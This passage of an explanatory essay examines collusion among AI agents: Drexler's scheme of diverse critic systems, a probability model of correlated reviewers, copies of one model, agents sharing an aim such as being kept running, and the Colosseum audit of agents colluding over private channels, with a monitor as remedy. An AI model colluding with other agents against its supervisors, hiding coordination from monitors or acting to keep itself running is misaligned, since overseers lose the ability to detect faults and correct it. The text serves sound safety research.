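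| Rewards | a penalty for suspicious prices | a bonus for finding a fault that others missed |

Decentralised learning fits this scheme less well, because it changes the number of agents and how they learn.

Foxabbott and colleagues report theoretical and experimental support for three interventions. Hammond and colleagues describe the tests as a small number of interventions in toy games (Hammond co-wrote both papers). The framework makes it easier to compare remedies, but a remedy that works in a market still needs testing in other settings.

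### Drexler's case for many different systems

Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people could get trustworthy answers from AI systems far more capable than themselves without trusting any single system.

In Drexler's proposal, several systems suggest answers or plans, others look for errors and deception, and people make the decisions. The systems differ in their training, information and aims. A deceptive answer succeeds only if every critic able to spot it stays silent.

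Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite ones that make it harder. The last column of the table compares these conditions with the market evidence from earlier sections.

| Easier | Harder | Evidence from markets |
|---|---|---|
| few agents | many agents | mostly agrees, with some exceptions |
| partial collusion is enough | collusion must be complete | one defector's effect depends on its size |
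| similar agents | diverse agents, some with opposed aims | mixed, since different language models often colluded too |
| free communication | restricted communication | agrees strongly in experiments with people |
| repeated decisions that others can observe | single decisions that are hard to observe | agrees in theory, but some programs without memory kept prices high |
| agents all know these conditions hold | agents lack this shared knowledge | no direct test |

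Drexler thinks developers would want most of the conditions in the second column anyway. Using several different systems tends to produce better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Developers can also use fixed models that treat each question as new, so the models have no history of cooperation to build on.

He mainly disputes the claim that highly capable systems will inevitably collude, so one example of a badly designed group colluding does not refute him. But he also claims that developers can "readily" avoid collusion, and he supports this practical claim with reasoning, not experiments.

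### Correlation can cancel the benefit of numbers

Suppose three AI systems check a piece of work, and each has a 0.2 probability of going along with a deception. If they decide independently, the probability that all three go along is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. If they are identical and always make the same choice, the probability is 0.2, the same as with a single system.

Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability c, something they have in common makes them all decide alike, and that otherwise they decide independently. The probability that all n agents go along is then

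c × 0.2 + (1 − c) × 0.2ⁿ

| Agents | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.027 | 0.104 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 0.2 |

However many agents there are, the probability never falls below c × 0.2. With three agents and c at 0.1, it is 0.027. Adding seven more agents lowers it to 0.020, while halving c instead lowers it to 0.018. Once there are a few agents, making them less alike can therefore reduce the probability more than adding others.

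Agents' decisions can be correlated even if the agents never exchange messages. Hammond and colleagues note that a common cause, such as shared training data, can be enough. Two AI reviewers might approve the same faulty program because neither can recognise the fault, and to an outsider this could look just like collusion.

The calculation also assumes that collusion requires every agent to join. If any two agents are enough, the probability that at least two go along is 0.104 with three independent agents and 0.62 with ten. Adding agents then makes collusion more likely, because a colluding agent has more potential partners.

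### Copies of one model

*ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, an online comment on Drexler's work, objects that the copies of ChatGPT are identical, which makes them closer to one large agent than to a society of different agents. Drexler already lists similarity as a danger, so the objection applies mainly to designs that treat ten copies as ten independent critics. In those designs, the number of agents would overstate the number of independent decisions, as it does when competitors buy pricing software from the same provider.

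Copies might also cooperate because they know they are alike. Hammond and colleagues describe reasoning from decision theory in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose. In the two-price market used earlier, each seller earns 1 if both charge 2 and 0.625 if both charge 0.5, while a lone undercutter earns 1.25 and its rival earns nothing. Suppose a seller believes there is a probability p that its rival will make the same choice it does. It expects to earn p if it charges 2 and 0.625p + 1.25(1 − p) if it charges 0.5, so it prefers the high price if p is above about 0.77. This reasoning applies even if the two sellers meet only once and neither can punish the other.

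Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Language models also often fail to cooperate, even when it would benefit them all. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared resources such as a fishing lake. The most advanced of 15 models avoided exhausting the resources in only 54 percent of cases.

A model can also favour writing like its own when it judges other agents' work, without any plan to collude. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* counts this as collusion, which it defines as an agent failing in its assigned role because of its interaction with other agents. Altering the text reduced superficial forms of this preference, but it could be hard to eliminate.

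### Agents with a shared aim

Sellers are tempted to undercut one another, but agents that share an aim may have no such temptation. If ten agents all want the company to keep them running, each gets the full benefit when they succeed, and none gains by exposing the others. An agent gains no more from cheating than from colluding, so the critical discount factor is zero for any number of agents. Hammond and colleagues count such cases as AI collusion, although the usual economic definitions assume that each party is tempted to compete.

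Different aims do not guarantee rivalry either, because two such agents may still both do better by cooperating against the people who supervise them. Drexler proposes giving some systems opposed aims, for example by rewarding critics for finding faults. This works only if the critics actually come to care more about finding faults than about anything they could gain by staying silent. The main disagreement is probably over whether training can reliably achieve this.

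Competition law offers another way to tempt colluders to defect. Authorities often waive or reduce the fine for the first cartel member to confess. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose adapting such leniency to AI agents, along with sanctions, monitoring, market design and governance. They also point to the unsolved problem of attribution, or working out which agents are responsible for coordinated behaviour. Like the critics in Drexler's proposal, an agent that reports others needs a reason to value the reward.

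### Agents that can talk to each other

In the market experiments with people, groups of four sellers competed hard when they could not communicate but kept prices high once they could exchange messages. AI agents that work in teams usually have to communicate to do their jobs, so a developer can seldom completely remove the risk that communication will help them collude.

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents coordinating through message boards may collude to pursue an aim other than the one they were given. It refers to an August 2026 report by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how agents behaved and collaborated in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

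### What the Colosseum audit measured

Nakamura and colleagues gave groups of language-model agents cooperative tasks, such as dividing up software jobs, scheduling hospital patients or arranging meetings. The agents discussed the task before acting. Because the researchers knew the group's intended objective, they could calculate how far its decisions fell short of that objective.

In the main test, two randomly chosen agents also received a private channel. Nothing in their instructions suggested that they should collude. The researchers compared each group with one that had only the public channel, using two measures:

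- Coalition advantage compares how much reward the pair and the other agents each missed. It is higher when the pair came closer to its best available choices than the others did.
- The judge score, from 0 to 5, is another language model's rating of how collusive the messages were.

Across 19 models, the private channel raised the judge score by an average of 0.51 (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31 points, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel had no reliable effect on what the agents did. Coalition advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, only slightly more than the half expected by chance.

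The rise in collusive talk is also hard to interpret. On one of the judge's scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message that Nakamura and colleagues show, an agent mostly divides up jobs with its partner to avoid duplicating work. The private channel also gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, and the researchers say they cannot fully separate the effect of this from the effect of secrecy.

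Researchers found a significant increase in coalition advantage for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, after they expanded the model's test from 10 to 50 starting conditions. They had chosen this model because its first result was high, and they treat the finding as exploratory. When they instructed the pair to maximise its own joint reward, coalition advantage increased in 15 of the 19 models.

Nakamura and colleagues report no comparison of larger and smaller groups, so the audit does not show whether collusion becomes harder as groups grow. They did vary how many agents were told to spread the same false claim about another agent. In most communication networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to that number, although the group's overall performance often changed less. In most groups, all the agents used the same model, so the audit leaves Drexler's argument about diversity largely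 untested.

An agent's role mattered a great deal in the hospital task. Colluding pairs achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that controlled shared supplies, so Nakamura and colleagues recommend monitoring such agents more closely. The effect resembles one in the market experiments, where a firm's size affected how much it could change prices.

The audit also tested a remedy, a monitor that read the private messages of agents instructed to collude and used the public channel to report any coordination it found. Over 40 paired runs, this cut coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. In Foxabbott and colleagues' terms, it changed what the other agents could observe. The monitor used the same model as the colluding agents, so copies do not always side with one another when they have different roles. But the monitor had clear instructions to report coordination, and the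 colluding agents colluded only because they were told to, so the result is weaker evidence about copies that share an aim of their own.
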